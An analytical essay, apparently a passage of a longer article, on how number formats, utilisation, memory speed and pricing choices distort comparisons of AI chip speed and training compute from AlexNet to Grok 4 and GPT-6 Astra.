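Two runs on the same data reach the same loss if they have the same N_eff. Since the number of operations is proportional to N, the value of an operation is proportional to (1 − e^(−P/γ))^3. This factor is close to 1 at high precision and falls increasingly fast as precision drops.

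Kumar and colleagues assume that the compute an operation takes is proportional to its bit length. The best length is then the one that gives the most N_eff per bit. Setting the derivative to zero gives e^x − 1 = 3x, where x = P/γ, and the solution, x ≈ 1.9, doesn't depend on the compute budget. They put the best length at 7 to 8 bits, so γ must be about 4 in this simplified form. That value gives the following exchange rates.

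| Bits | Value of one operation | Operations per second | Progress per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.06 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 2 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 4 | 1.07 |

All figures are relative to 16 bits. By this account, moving from 32 bits to 16 loses almost nothing, moving to 8 gains more than it loses, and moving from 8 to 4 loses more than it gains. A 4-bit model would need 3.75 times as many parameters as a 16-bit one, which is consistent with Kumar and colleagues' warning that using fewer than 4 bits would require models more than four times as large.

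In the larger experiments, an 8-bit operation appears to be worth about 0.9 or more, instead of the formula's 0.68, and a 4-bit one about 0.63, instead of 0.27. This is probably because DeepSeek and Nvidia used finer scales and left the most sensitive steps in longer formats, while the formula describes networks with much simpler rounding. The measured values seem the better guide for the big runs on today's charts. The formula is more useful for its shape, which explains why two halvings of format length that look the same on a specification sheet can reduce an operation's worth by very different amounts.

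Counting all operations alike is defensible for 32-bit and 16-bit formats. At 8 bits, the error is probably below 10 percent, and about a third at worst. At 4 bits, a simple count overstates the useful work by a factor of 1.6 to 4.

Even these corrections require knowing which number format was used, and Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, could not establish when 8-bit training became common. This uncertainty barely affects the overall trend, because total training compute grew so much. If GPT-6 Astra trained entirely in 8 bits, the formula's steep discount would reduce its compute from 2 billion times AlexNet's to 1.3 billion times, and average growth from 4.6× to 4.5× a year. Discounts make a larger difference when comparing chip speeds. The B300 is 8,900 times as fast as AlexNet's card with no discount, about 5,600 times as fast with the measured discount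 for 4-bit operations, and about 2,300 times as fast with the formula's.

### How much of the peak does a training run get?

OpenAI's assumption of 33 percent utilization for GPUs was about right for AlexNet, and later language models fall in much the same range. The figures below for GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM come from Google's *PaLM* (2022), and those for Llama 3 come from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

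| Training run | Chips | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 2 GTX 580s | 29–34% (32-bit) |
| GPT-3 (2020) | V100s | 21% (16-bit) |
| Gopher (2021) | 4,096 Google TPU v3s | 33% (16-bit) |
| PaLM (2022) | 6,144 Google TPU v4s | 46% (16-bit) |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | up to 16,384 H100s | 38–43% (16-bit) |

AlexNet needed only two cards to work together, while thousands of H100s have to stay synchronized for weeks. Better software and faster links between chips have roughly cancelled out the difficulty of using so many at once. The ratio of peak speeds is therefore close to the ratio of delivered speeds in comparisons across the decade. From AlexNet to Llama 3, the peak ratio understates the delivered ratio by a factor of 1.1 to 1.5.

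Utilisation figures also depend on whether the developer counts repeated operations. To save memory, a program can throw away results of the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass. The chip then does 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6. A run that uses 40 percent of peak for necessary operations would show 53 percent if its developer counted the repeated ones too. The figures for the language models above exclude repeated operations.

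The format matters as well. DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 2.664 million H800 hours:

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

3.3 × 10^24 FLOP ÷ (2.664 × 10^6 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip

The H800 has the same peak speeds as the H100, so this is 35 percent of its 16-bit peak but only 17 percent of its 8-bit peak. (Both shares would be slightly higher if the shortcut counted attention's comparisons between tokens.) Meta's H100s delivered about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s each with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek's chips were therefore slower in practice, although their main format had twice the peak speed.

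FP8 may still have helped DeepSeek. Mixture-of-experts models need a lot of communication, and the H800 is an export version of the H100 with slower links to other chips. But applying the hardware method with the usual 33 percent utilization and the 8-bit peak would have given almost twice DeepSeek-V3's actual training compute.

This is partly because FP8 speeds up only some of the work. If the large multiplications take 80 percent of the time and FP8 doubles their speed, the whole run is only 1.67 times as fast. Micikevicius and colleagues note that most other steps, such as normalisation and weight updates, are limited by memory speed, so faster arithmetic does not speed them up.

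### What do the figures on paper assume?

Nvidia calculates peak speeds at the boost clock, the highest rate at which the chip's circuits can run. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that a chip can hold this rate only for a limited time before it exceeds its power limit and gets too hot. So no program, however well written, could average 100 percent of peak for weeks. The GTX 580 ran at a fixed clock, so its peak speed was a more realistic target than an H100's.

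A chip's name may not be enough to determine its speed either. The full H100 design has 18,432 general-purpose 32-bit cores, but the products Nvidia sells have 16,896 or 14,592 switched on, depending on the board. The spare cores let Nvidia sell chips with small manufacturing defects. One version therefore has 16 percent more active cores than the other, and readers can't tell which was used if a paper mentions only H100s.

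Software makes a bigger difference between manufacturers. AMD's MI300X has a higher peak speed than the H100, but Pilz and colleagues report that the research firm SemiAnalysis judged it less useful for large-scale training. They expect similar problems with Chinese chips, whose software is less mature than Nvidia's. A slow network between chips also lowers utilisation, but an owner can replace it for about 10 to 20 percent of the cost of the whole system.

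The choice of test can distort comparisons even more. The Top500 list ranks supercomputers by LINPACK, which measures how fast they solve large systems of equations with 64-bit numbers.

| System | LINPACK speed (64-bit) | Peak speed (8-bit) |
|---|---|---|
| Eagle (Microsoft) | 5.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s | 2.9 × 10^19 OP/s |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s | 4.3 × 10^18 OP/s |
| Eagle ÷ Fugaku | 1.3 | 6.7 |

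Eagle leads Fugaku by about a quarter on LINPACK but nearly sevenfold at 8 bits, because Fugaku has no GPUs or other chips built for short number formats. Unlike the LINPACK figures, the 8-bit figures are peaks rather than measurements, so the gap in real AI work could be larger or smaller.

Pilz and colleagues note that before tensor cores, chips' speeds in different number formats rose and fell together. The K computer's LINPACK score in 2011 was therefore a reasonable guide to its capacity for deep learning, at least on paper. For a machine from the 2020s, the score can be wrong by most of an order of magnitude.

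### Why has slow memory not held back training?

Arithmetic has sped up much faster than memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of each year's best Nvidia data-centre chip grew 68.7 percent a year from 2007 to 2025, while off-chip memory bandwidth grew 29.6 percent. The number of operations a chip can do for each byte it reads therefore rose 30.2 percent a year, doubling every 2.6 years. In FP16, it rose from about 29 on the P100 to about 275 on the B200.

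A program keeps such a chip busy only if it does enough arithmetic with each number it fetches. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n^3 operations. In FP16, the chip has to read two matrices and write one, which is 6n^2 bytes, so the operations per byte are:

2n^3 ÷ 6n^2 = n ÷ 3

A matrix has to be at least about 86 numbers wide on a P100, and about 825 on a B200, before arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth limits speed. Tensor cores raised this threshold. Shorter number formats hardly change it, because they speed up the arithmetic and shrink the data by about the same factor.

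The matrices in large language models are many thousands of numbers wide, far above the threshold, so utilisation in large runs has held up even though memory fell so far behind. The threshold rose with newer chips, but developers made their networks bigger over the same period.

Small networks can fall far short of a new chip's peak speed. *AutoBCI* (Jiang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) had AI models design networks of at most one million parameters to classify recordings of brain activity, and trained them in BF16 on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. A network that size has room for only one 825 × 825 layer, which has 680,000 weights, so most of its layers would be too small to make full use of the tensor cores on a chip with the B200's balance. Halving the length of the numbers could still save some memory traffic, but it wouldn't reduce fixed delays such as the time it takes to start each operation.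 DanNet had a similar problem in 2011, when it used 3 percent of its card's peak. Much of the growth in peak speed since then doesn't make networks this small run faster.

### Why is running a finished model different?

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before, so in principle the chips have to read the model's weights from memory again for every token. During training, they can process thousands of tokens each time they read the weights.

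Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. In 4-bit form, the weights take up 500 gigabytes. The rack can read 576,000 gigabytes per second, so reading the weights once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. It reads them once per token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 870 milliseconds. The arithmetic for that answer takes less than one millisecond in total. While serving a single user, the rack would use less than a thousandth of its peak arithmetic speed.

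Serving many users at once helps, because one reading of the weights can produce a token for each of them. For B users who each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000, Epoch AI estimates the time as whichever of these is longer:

arithmetic: 1.5 × B milliseconds

memory: 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

Memory limits speed below about 870 users, and arithmetic limits it above that. With 25,000 tokens of input, the switch comes at about 130 users, because arithmetic grows faster than memory traffic as the text gets longer. Epoch AI fitted the model to 111 real test runs and found that the chips reached about 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed when arithmetic was the limit, and about 30 percent of their peak memory speed when memory was.

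Nvidia's H20 is the clearest case of a chip whose peak speed is a poor guide to its usefulness. Nvidia designed it to comply with US export rules, with about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed. But it reads about 4,000 gigabytes per second from memory, compared with the H100's 3,350, and according to Pilz and colleagues, it matches the H100 on some inference work. They recommend comparing chips by operations per second for training, and by memory speed for inference and work with long texts.

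Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and for communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines this index with chip sales data. The world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6× in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6×. Each unit of 8-bit speed could therefore support about 77 percent more agent work than a year earlier.

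A rack of GB300s is 50 percent faster in FP4 than a rack of GB200s and has 54 percent more memory, but its memory speed is the same, and the B300 chip inside it is no faster than the B200 on 8-bit numbers. The extra memory lets the rack hold more users' texts at once, so it can do more work each time it reads the weights. A count of 8-bit operations does not reflect either improvement.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that total memory speed was growing 4.1× a year and computing capacity 3.4×, and that the capacity to run a fixed model would grow at about the slower of these rates for both short and long texts. Li's larger gap covers a single year and one kind of work. Still, a chart of peak 4-bit speeds exaggerates how much faster chips have become at training, while a chart of peak 8-bit speeds can understate how much more work they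 can do with finished models.

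## Does counting in dollars remove the distortion?

Counting in dollars seems to avoid several of these problems. A B300 is a much bigger product than an older GPU, but it also costs more, so dividing speed by price corrects for the difference in size. Dollars also tie hardware to budgets, because a laboratory usually decides how much it can spend, and the price then determines how many operations it gets.

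Speed per dollar still depends on the number format used to measure speed. It also depends on whether the price is for a gaming card or a data-centre chip, the launch price or what buyers paid, for the bare chip or the whole server, and in today's dollars or those of the time.

### What do the 32-bit studies find?

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI collected prices and 32-bit speeds for 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95 percent interval 2.24 to 2.72), or grew 33 percent a year. Within the same data, growth was 26 percent a year for the GPUs that offered the best value in each month, and 40 percent for 26 GPUs that researchers commonly used for machine learning. They suspected that the 40 percent figure partly reflected laboratories spending more on top GPUs, so they recommended a doubling time of about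 2.5 years.

They also tried 16-bit speeds and found nearly the same growth rate, but used 32-bit speeds because they had more data for them. The 16-bit test covered only 91 GPUs, and the interval for its growth rate ran from 21 to 51 percent a year, so it could hardly have detected a real difference. In an earlier study by Bergal, which they tabulate, the rates did differ. Speed per dollar grew 17 percent a year for 32-bit arithmetic, 26 percent for 16-bit, and 47 percent for 16-bit multiply-adds that the chip does in a single step, although the last figure is based on nine data points.

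Hobbhahn later wrote that the 2022 result was still accurate in a narrow sense but might have misled people. FP32 was "just not the right thing to look at in modern ML", because it leaves out tensor cores and shorter formats, and the researchers had known this when they published. The result had also led Hobbhahn to believe that computing power was growing more slowly than people thought. Hobbhahn still credits most of the progress to bigger budgets, but now thinks effective compute is probably growing faster than Moore's law.

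Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) still uses this measure, plotting 32-bit speed for GPUs that trained large models or were designed for machine learning. Its notes state, however, that training usually runs in faster, lower-precision formats.

According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) found in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* that the cost of 32-bit speed, not counting tensor cores, fell by about 24 percent a year across gaming, workstation and data-centre GPUs. That is equivalent to a 32 percent annual rise in speed per dollar (1 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 1.32). The average changes in speed and price from the same study imply a rise of only 24 percent, so the true figure may be somewhere in between.

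For data-centre GPUs alone, Del Sozzo and colleagues get 31 percent a year at 32 bits. The closeness of the two results overstates how much the studies agree, because they differ on both the numerator and the denominator.

| GPUs | 32-bit speed per year | Price per year | Speed per dollar per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes (Baily and colleagues) | +23% | −1% | +24% to +32% |
| Nvidia data-centre (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | +51% | +15% | +31% |

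Data-centre chips sped up about twice as fast, but much of that came from making the product bigger and more expensive. In this case, counting in dollars removes most of the gap between two very different trends in speed, as its advocates hope. Part of the agreement is luck, though, because Del Sozzo and colleagues count TF32 as 32-bit arithmetic and Baily and colleagues leave it out.

### What changes with shorter formats?

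Del Sozzo and colleagues find a higher rate at 16 bits: 41 percent a year, or 50 percent with sparsity. The difference between 31 and 41 percent a year compounds to a factor of about 3.5 over the 18 years of their data.

Memory per dollar has improved far more slowly than arithmetic per dollar. Memory size per dollar grew 9 percent a year and memory speed per dollar 8 percent. Over the same 18 years, 16-bit arithmetic per dollar grew almost 500-fold, while memory speed per dollar grew only about fourfold. A chart of arithmetic per dollar can therefore be very misleading for running trained models, where memory is often the limit.

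In 2026, Epoch AI published a series that tries to avoid choosing one format. It uses Total Processing Performance, or speed multiplied by bit length, and covers 24 types of AI chip. It also gives more weight to chips that sold well:

performance per dollar = total TPP of the chips sold in a quarter ÷ total amount spent on them

This measure improves on studies that count a rare chip as heavily as a popular one. By this measure, performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent.

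Growth was about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then sped up to roughly a doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The two main Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300, made up 20 percent of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 79 percent a year later. So the fitted rate of 49 percent a year describes a single change of generation in three years of data. Calculated from only the first and last quarters, the rate is 40 percent a year. Data ending in mid-2024 would have suggested that progress in price-performance was nearly over.

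### One comparison, four answers

Epoch AI illustrates the longer trend with the P100 of 2016 and the GB300 of 2025. After adjustment for inflation, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as a P100 did at launch. It does about 200 times as much work, weighted by bit length:

200 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 36

Epoch AI gives 37, presumably from unrounded figures. The next table keeps the same prices and changes only the measure of speed. Its 32-bit and 16-bit rows use the B300's speeds because the B300 is the chip inside a GB300.

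| Measure of speed | GB300 ÷ P100 | Per dollar | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, general-purpose cores | 8× | 1.5× | 5% |
| 16-bit, best available cores | 130× | 24× | 42% |
| Weighted by bit length | 200× | 37× | 49% |
| 16-bit then, 4-bit now, unadjusted | 800× | 145× | 74% |

The price is the same in every row, but the bottom figure is almost 100 times the top one, so dividing by dollars does not reduce the effect of number format.

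Even the bit-weighted figure depends on the number format. A GB300 with 200 times the P100's TPP of 304 would have a TPP of about 60,000, which the B300 comes close to only in FP4. At the B300's FP8 TPP of 36,000, the GB300 would be about 120 times as fast as the P100 and 22 times as fast per dollar.

This affects the 2026 series too. Epoch AI rates the GB300 at 2.33 times an H100's performance per dollar, compared with 1.76 for the GB200. For a developer who trains in 8 bits, the GB300 would rate about 1.4, making it worse value than the GB200. The GB300 accounted for more than half of all spending in the last quarter of 2025. Rating it by its 8-bit speed would lower that quarter's average by about a fifth and cut growth between the first and last quarters from 40 to about 29 percent a year. Buyers may well have wanted the GB300 for its 4-bit speed or extra memory, but the gain depends on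 whether they use them.

### From gaming cards to data-centre chips

AlexNet's GTX 580 cost about $500 at release, or 3.2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per dollar at 32 bits. In Epoch AI's figures, an H100 cost $26,000 in 2025, and a GB300 has 3.8 times its TPP and 2.33 times its performance per dollar, which implies a price of about $42,000 for the GB300. At that price, the GB300's general-purpose cores deliver 1.9 × 10^9 FLOP/s per dollar, 40 percent less than AlexNet's card. US consumer prices rose by almost half over this period, and adjusting for that brings the two roughly level.

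With tensor cores and 16-bit numbers, the GB300 delivers about 19 times as much speed per dollar as the GTX 580 from 2010, or 28 times after inflation. The 19-fold gain works out to 22 percent a year, about half the rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues find.

The change from a gaming card to a data-centre chip explains most of the gap. Nvidia's data-centre cards always offered much less peak speed per dollar than its gaming cards. The C870 of 2007, the earliest data-centre card in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, offered about 2.3 × 10^8 FLOP/s per dollar. If that had improved at their 32-bit rate until late 2010, when the GTX 580 came out, a data-centre card would have offered about 6 × 10^8. The GTX 580, the gaming card used to train AlexNet, offered five times as much.

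| Starting card | Speed per dollar, GB300 ÷ starting card | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| GTX 580, gaming, 2010 | 19× | 22% |
| C870, data-centre, 2007 | 260× | 36% |

A comparison that starts with AlexNet's card and ends with a data-centre chip therefore understates the improvement in data-centre hardware by a factor of about five, whereas the distortion usually makes progress look larger.

The 19-fold figure is still a fair account of what changed for people buying the hardware, though it poorly reflects how the technology changed. Krizhevsky and colleagues could train a record-breaking network on gaming cards, but the developers of today's largest models have to pay for chips with much more memory and fast links to thousands of others.

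### Which price?

Large data-centre chips often have no official price. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the release price as more of a theoretical notion than a published number, because big customers negotiate their own deals. They had to leave about a third of their GPUs out of the per-dollar analysis. The highest price in their data, apparently the B300's, is $55,000, about 30 percent more than Epoch AI's figures imply for the version of the same chip in the GB300.

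Chip prices also change after launch. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. The same chip therefore provided 15 percent more compute per dollar in 2025 than in 2023, which a study of launch prices would miss. Epoch AI would miss similar changes for nearly every other chip, because it keeps only one price for each.

A larger problem is that the price includes the seller's profit. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate that making an H100 costs about $5,300, less than a fifth of what buyers paid. This matters most when comparing Nvidia with companies that design their own chips. Epoch AI rates Google's TPU v6e at 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar, but it uses the price that Google pays its manufacturing partners. An H100 priced at its manufacturing cost would have almost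 five times its usual performance per dollar. Nvidia's margin could therefore account for most of the TPU's apparent lead. Epoch AI partly acknowledges this, noting that its method makes chips of this kind look better.

Then there is everything around the chip. Cottier and colleagues compared the price of Nvidia's eight-GPU servers with the price of eight separate GPUs. The server cost 1.54 times as much for the P100, 1.69 times for the V100 and 1.66 times for the A100. Connecting servers into a cluster adds roughly another 23 percent. Using their average for the server:

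full price per chip = chip price × 1.64 × 1.23 ≈ 2 × chip price

Including the servers halves performance per dollar but leaves its growth almost the same, because the ratio barely changed over these three generations. The ratio may not cancel out in a comparison that goes back to 2012, because AlexNet's two cards were in a single computer and needed no cluster network.

Inflation is the easiest of these choices to handle. Epoch AI's series grows 49 percent a year in constant dollars and 45 percent in the dollars of the time. Del Sozzo and colleagues don't adjust for inflation, so their 41 percent would be about 44 percent in constant dollars. The difference is negligible over three years, but over 15 it changes the total by almost half.

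Our World in Data adjusts for inflation with the US consumer price index, which it chose after some internal debate because no comprehensive index exists for AI-specific goods. Dollars adjusted this way measure what else the buyer could have bought with the money, not how much computing it bought. Dividing by an index of chip prices would measure the computing, but it would also remove the improvement that a chart of price-performance is meant to show.

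### How would an economist compare the chips?

Statistical agencies face the same problem whenever a product improves faster than its price changes. The simplest solution is a matched-model index, which tracks the price of each unchanged model from one period to the next and averages the changes. Applied to Epoch AI's prices, it would show the H100 getting about 7 percent cheaper each year, but no change for the GB200 or GB300, since each has only one price. The index would therefore barely reflect the arrival of Blackwell, which caused most of the improvement in the 2026 series.

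The method can work when the price of an old model drops as soon as a better one appears. *Breaking Moore's Law Does Not Compute* describes how the method failed for ordinary processors. After 2008, the official US producer price index for chips levelled off, partly because older chips stayed on price lists at their old prices. The economist Oliner pointed out that the Bureau of Labor Statistics could see neither the real transaction prices nor how many of the old chips were selling. When Oliner and other economists adjusted prices for performance, they found that prices had kept falling sharply.

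They used a hedonic index, which estimates from many products how much buyers pay for each feature, then tracks the price of a fixed set of features. The first such study of computers, by Gregory Chow, used multiplication time, memory size and access time for machines sold between 1955 and 1965.

A hedonic index of AI chips would have a clear advantage over speed per dollar because it could put a value on memory. Nvidia's H20 has about a seventh of an H100's arithmetic speed, but Epoch AI's figures imply that it sold for nearly half as much, which gives it a third of the H100's TPP per dollar. Buyers still spent $4.4 billion on it in the first quarter of 2025. A hedonic index might attribute much of the price to the H20's fast memory, but that could be a mistake, since export rules kept those buyers from getting anything better. The results would also depend on which speed was put into the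 equation, because Blackwell chips look overpriced by 32-bit speed but underpriced by 4-bit speed.

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, took a third approach and measured the cost of doing a task. The unit of performance is the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds. Nordhaus compared 253 devices, using addition time for the earliest machines and tests using complex programs for recent ones, and linked the measures into one series. Performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since manual calculation, depending on the standard. Prices fell much faster by this method than in official statistics.

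The 45-fold gap between those two results shows how much the choice of standard matters, even in a careful study. The underlying data may also have problems. AI Impacts' *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset* warns that figures from a 2001 draft appear to differ from other sources by orders of magnitude, for reasons its compilers had not investigated. Shape of Code's *How has the price of a computer changed over time?* (2025) points out that the price of a basic operation can be calculated for any machine but doesn't reflect how much data the machine can store or how fast it can move data in and out. The same objection applies to AI chips, because memory per dollar has improved so little.

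Nordhaus also writes that an ideal index would need a changing mix of tasks, the price of each, and, for tasks that nobody yet performs, the lowest price at which demand would be zero. No such data exist for computers in general. They are even harder to imagine for AI, because in 2012 no machine at any price could do most of what people now pay language models to do. A more practical version would fix one task, such as training AlexNet with its original program, and record the cost on each new chip. That would avoid the argument about formats, but a GB300 would be idle much of the time because the network is so small.

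Broad measures of the price of computation do not necessarily track its price on AI chips. Coyle and Hampton (2023) accounted for new types of chip and cloud computing, and found that the cost of computation had kept falling rapidly since the mid-2010s, though more slowly than before. Tensor cores were reducing the cost of neural-network arithmetic unusually fast during part of that slowdown.

### Training costs compared with operations

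The estimated cost of a whole training run varies with the accounting method even more than the estimated price of a chip does. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, but that the training run cost $40 million, counting only energy and the value the hardware lost while in use. Renting the same capacity from a cloud company would typically have cost about twice the smaller figure.

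To get the smaller figure, Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip's value falls as newer chips offer better price-performance. A year after it becomes available, a chip retains about 72 percent of its price. The hardware cost of a run is then roughly:

value of a chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and the 0.32 comes from an older 32-bit trend in price-performance. With Epoch AI's current rate of 49 percent a year, the 0.32 would become about 0.40, and the estimated cost of a run on new chips would rise by nearly a quarter. The cost estimate therefore depends partly on the number format used to measure price-performance.

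The same formula gives a remarkable result for AlexNet. Its two cards ran for about 264 chip-hours in total. If they were a year and a half old, each was worth about $308:

308 × 264 ÷ 8,760 × 0.32 ≈ $3

AlexNet used up about three dollars' worth of graphics card. Chips make up 44 percent of the cost of a frontier training run on average, which would be about $18 million for GPT-4. That is six million times as much as AlexNet, for about 45 million times as many operations. Operations per dollar therefore rose only seven- or eightfold in ten and a half years, or 21 percent a year. This is close to the 22 percent found above for the GTX 580 and GB300. Both rates are low because they start from the cheap gaming cards that AlexNet ran on.

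Within the era of large runs, the estimated growth rate depends less on how cost is counted. Cottier and colleagues find that the cost of frontier runs rose 2.4× a year from 2016 to 2023, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0× to 2.9×. Using either cloud prices or purchase costs instead gives 2.5×. Leaving out models trained on Google's TPUs raises the rate more, to about 2.9×.

Google did not sell TPUs, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate their price. For the TPU v4 they used about $5,200, the geometric mean of a manufacturing cost of about $2,200 and an equivalent GPU price of about $12,100. On their estimates, Gemini Ultra, which was trained on TPUs, cost $30 million, less than GPT-4, although it used more than twice as many operations. That implies a threefold gain in operations per dollar within nine months, which is not believable as hardware progress alone. Pricing the TPUs like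 GPUs would remove much of that gain.

Training compute for frontier models grew about 4.2× a year after 2018, so the 2.4× annual growth in cost implies that operations per dollar rose by about 75 percent a year. If cost grew 2.9× a year instead, the rise would be 45 percent, which is much closer to the results of the chip price studies. The periods and models don't match exactly, and better utilisation or a move to shorter number formats could also have raised operations per dollar.

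Epoch AI now puts growth in training costs at 3.5× a year, alongside 5× a year for training compute:

5 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 1.43

This means about 43 percent more operations per dollar each year, close to its separate estimate of 49 percent for chips. The agreement gives some support for the recent trend, though the two estimates share much of their data.

The record cost of a single run has risen more slowly. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch AI's database to track the most expensive known run, and finds that its cost grew about tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, after inflation. At 3.5× a year it would have grown about 65-fold, and at Cottier and colleagues' older rate about 18-fold. GPT-4 was unusually expensive for its date, which makes later growth look slow, and companies may have paid for larger runs without publishing enough to estimate their cost. Cottier and colleagues' projection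 of a billion-dollar run by the start of 2027 could still prove right, but no known run had come close by July 2026.

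## How much of the gap is hardware, spending or better algorithms?

Grok 4 took about a billion times as many operations to train as AlexNet. Its developer used far more chips than Krizhevsky and colleagues had, each chip was faster, and the run lasted longer. Enough is public about Grok 4 to estimate how much each factor contributed. GPT-6 Astra was probably a larger run, but OpenAI has not said how long it took. The ratio doesn't include better algorithms, because they change how much a developer gets out of each operation.

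### Splitting the billion

By the hardware method, the ratio between two runs is the product of their ratios in chip count, peak speed, training time and utilisation. AlexNet's two GTX 580s ran for about 5.5 days, or 264 chip-hours in total. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million hours on H100s. If those chips worked in 16 bits, the ratios are:

total compute: (5 × 10^26) ÷ (4.7 × 10^17) ≈ 1.06 billion

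peak speed per chip: (9.9 × 10^14) ÷ (1.58 × 10^12) ≈ 630

chip-hours: 246 million ÷ 264 ≈ 930,000

utilisation: 1.06 billion ÷ (630 × 930,000) ≈ 1.8

The speed ratio is the product of two gains. On 32-bit numbers, an H100's general-purpose cores are 42 times as fast as a GTX 580. Switching to 16-bit numbers and tensor cores multiplies the H100's speed by another 15, with a factor of 2 from the shorter numbers and about 7.5 from the tensor cores.

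Epoch AI doesn't give a separate chip count or duration, so dividing the chip-hours between them requires a guess. The run would have lasted 102 days with 100,000 chips, roughly the number xAI had for its previous model, Grok 3, or 51 days with 200,000. The table assumes 100,000 chips.

| Cause | Factor | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 50,000× | 15.6 | 52% |
| Faster 32-bit arithmetic | 42× | 5.4 | 18% |
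| Longer run | 19× | 4.2 | 14% |
| 16-bit numbers and tensor cores | 15× | 3.9 | 13% |
| Higher utilisation | 1.8× | 0.9 | 3% |
| Total | 1.06 billion× | 30.0 | 100% |

If xAI used 200,000 chips, one doubling would be attributed to more chips instead of longer training. More chips would then account for 55 percent of the growth and longer training for 11 percent.

The last cause in the table, a 1.8-fold rise in the share of peak speed used, is the least believable. AlexNet used about 31 percent of its cards' peak, so that rise would put Grok 4 at 57 percent, well above the 38 to 46 percent that Meta and Google reported for their big runs. Grok 4's training also included a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and learns from their grades. Generating text makes poor use of a chip's arithmetic units, so 57 percent looks even less likely.

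Part of the training may have used 8-bit numbers, for which the H100's peak is twice as high. In that case the run needed only 28 percent of that peak. The estimates may also be off, since Epoch AI warns that it based both the operations and the chip-hours largely on xAI's public statements, "which are often vague". At 40 percent of the 16-bit peak, 246 million chip-hours would give 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 5 × 10^26. Average growth since AlexNet would then fall only from 5.1× to 5.0× a year.

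Two other training runs provide a check on the split. Llama 3.1 405B is the better documented, because Epoch AI could calculate its compute, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, from the model's size and training data, and Meta published the chip count and utilisation. For GPT-6 Astra, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports more than 100,000 GPUs at a single site in Texas. They were Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, which have a dense 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The run lengths below are calculated from the other factors, assuming 40 percent utilisation for both models.

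| Factor since AlexNet | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Grok 4 (2025) | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 81 million× | 1.06 billion× | 2.1 billion× |
| Peak speed per chip | 630× | 630× | 1,600× |
| Number of chips | 8,200× | 50,000× | 50,000× |
| Run length | 12× (68 days) | 19× (102 days) | 21× (116 days) |
| Utilisation | 1.3× | 1.8× | 1.3× |

The training times calculated for Llama and Astra are plausible, which gives some support to the compute estimates. Astra's run would be shorter if OpenAI used 8-bit numbers or many more than 100,000 chips.

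Mistaking GPUs for server racks can overstate the hardware by a factor of 72. OpenAI's own figure for Astra counts GPUs, but PC Gamer describes the hardware as more than 100,000 server racks. Each of these racks holds 72 GPUs, so that would be more than 7.2 million GPUs, which could have finished the training in less than two days.

### What if chips had only their 32-bit speed?

If xAI had used the same number of chips for the same number of hours, but only at the H100's 32-bit speed on general-purpose cores, its total compute would have been one-fifteenth as large. Compute would then have grown 72-million-fold since AlexNet, or 4.1× a year instead of 5.1×.

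The same change has a much larger effect on chip speed:

| Between AlexNet and Grok 4 | With 16-bit numbers and tensor cores | With 32-bit speed only |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5.1× a year | 4.1× a year |
| Speed of the chip used | 66% a year | 34% a year |

The factor of 15 is 3.9 doublings, which is 42 percent of the doublings in chip speed but only 13 percent of those in training compute. Switching formats can therefore double or halve the growth rate on a chart of chip speeds, while most of the growth in training compute remains whatever the format.

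The 4.1× is not a corrected growth rate, because xAI did carry out the operations, and a 16-bit operation is about as useful for training as a 32-bit one. Removing only the effect of shorter numbers, a factor of 2, would lower growth to 4.8× a year. With slower chips, xAI might also have bought more of them or trained for longer.

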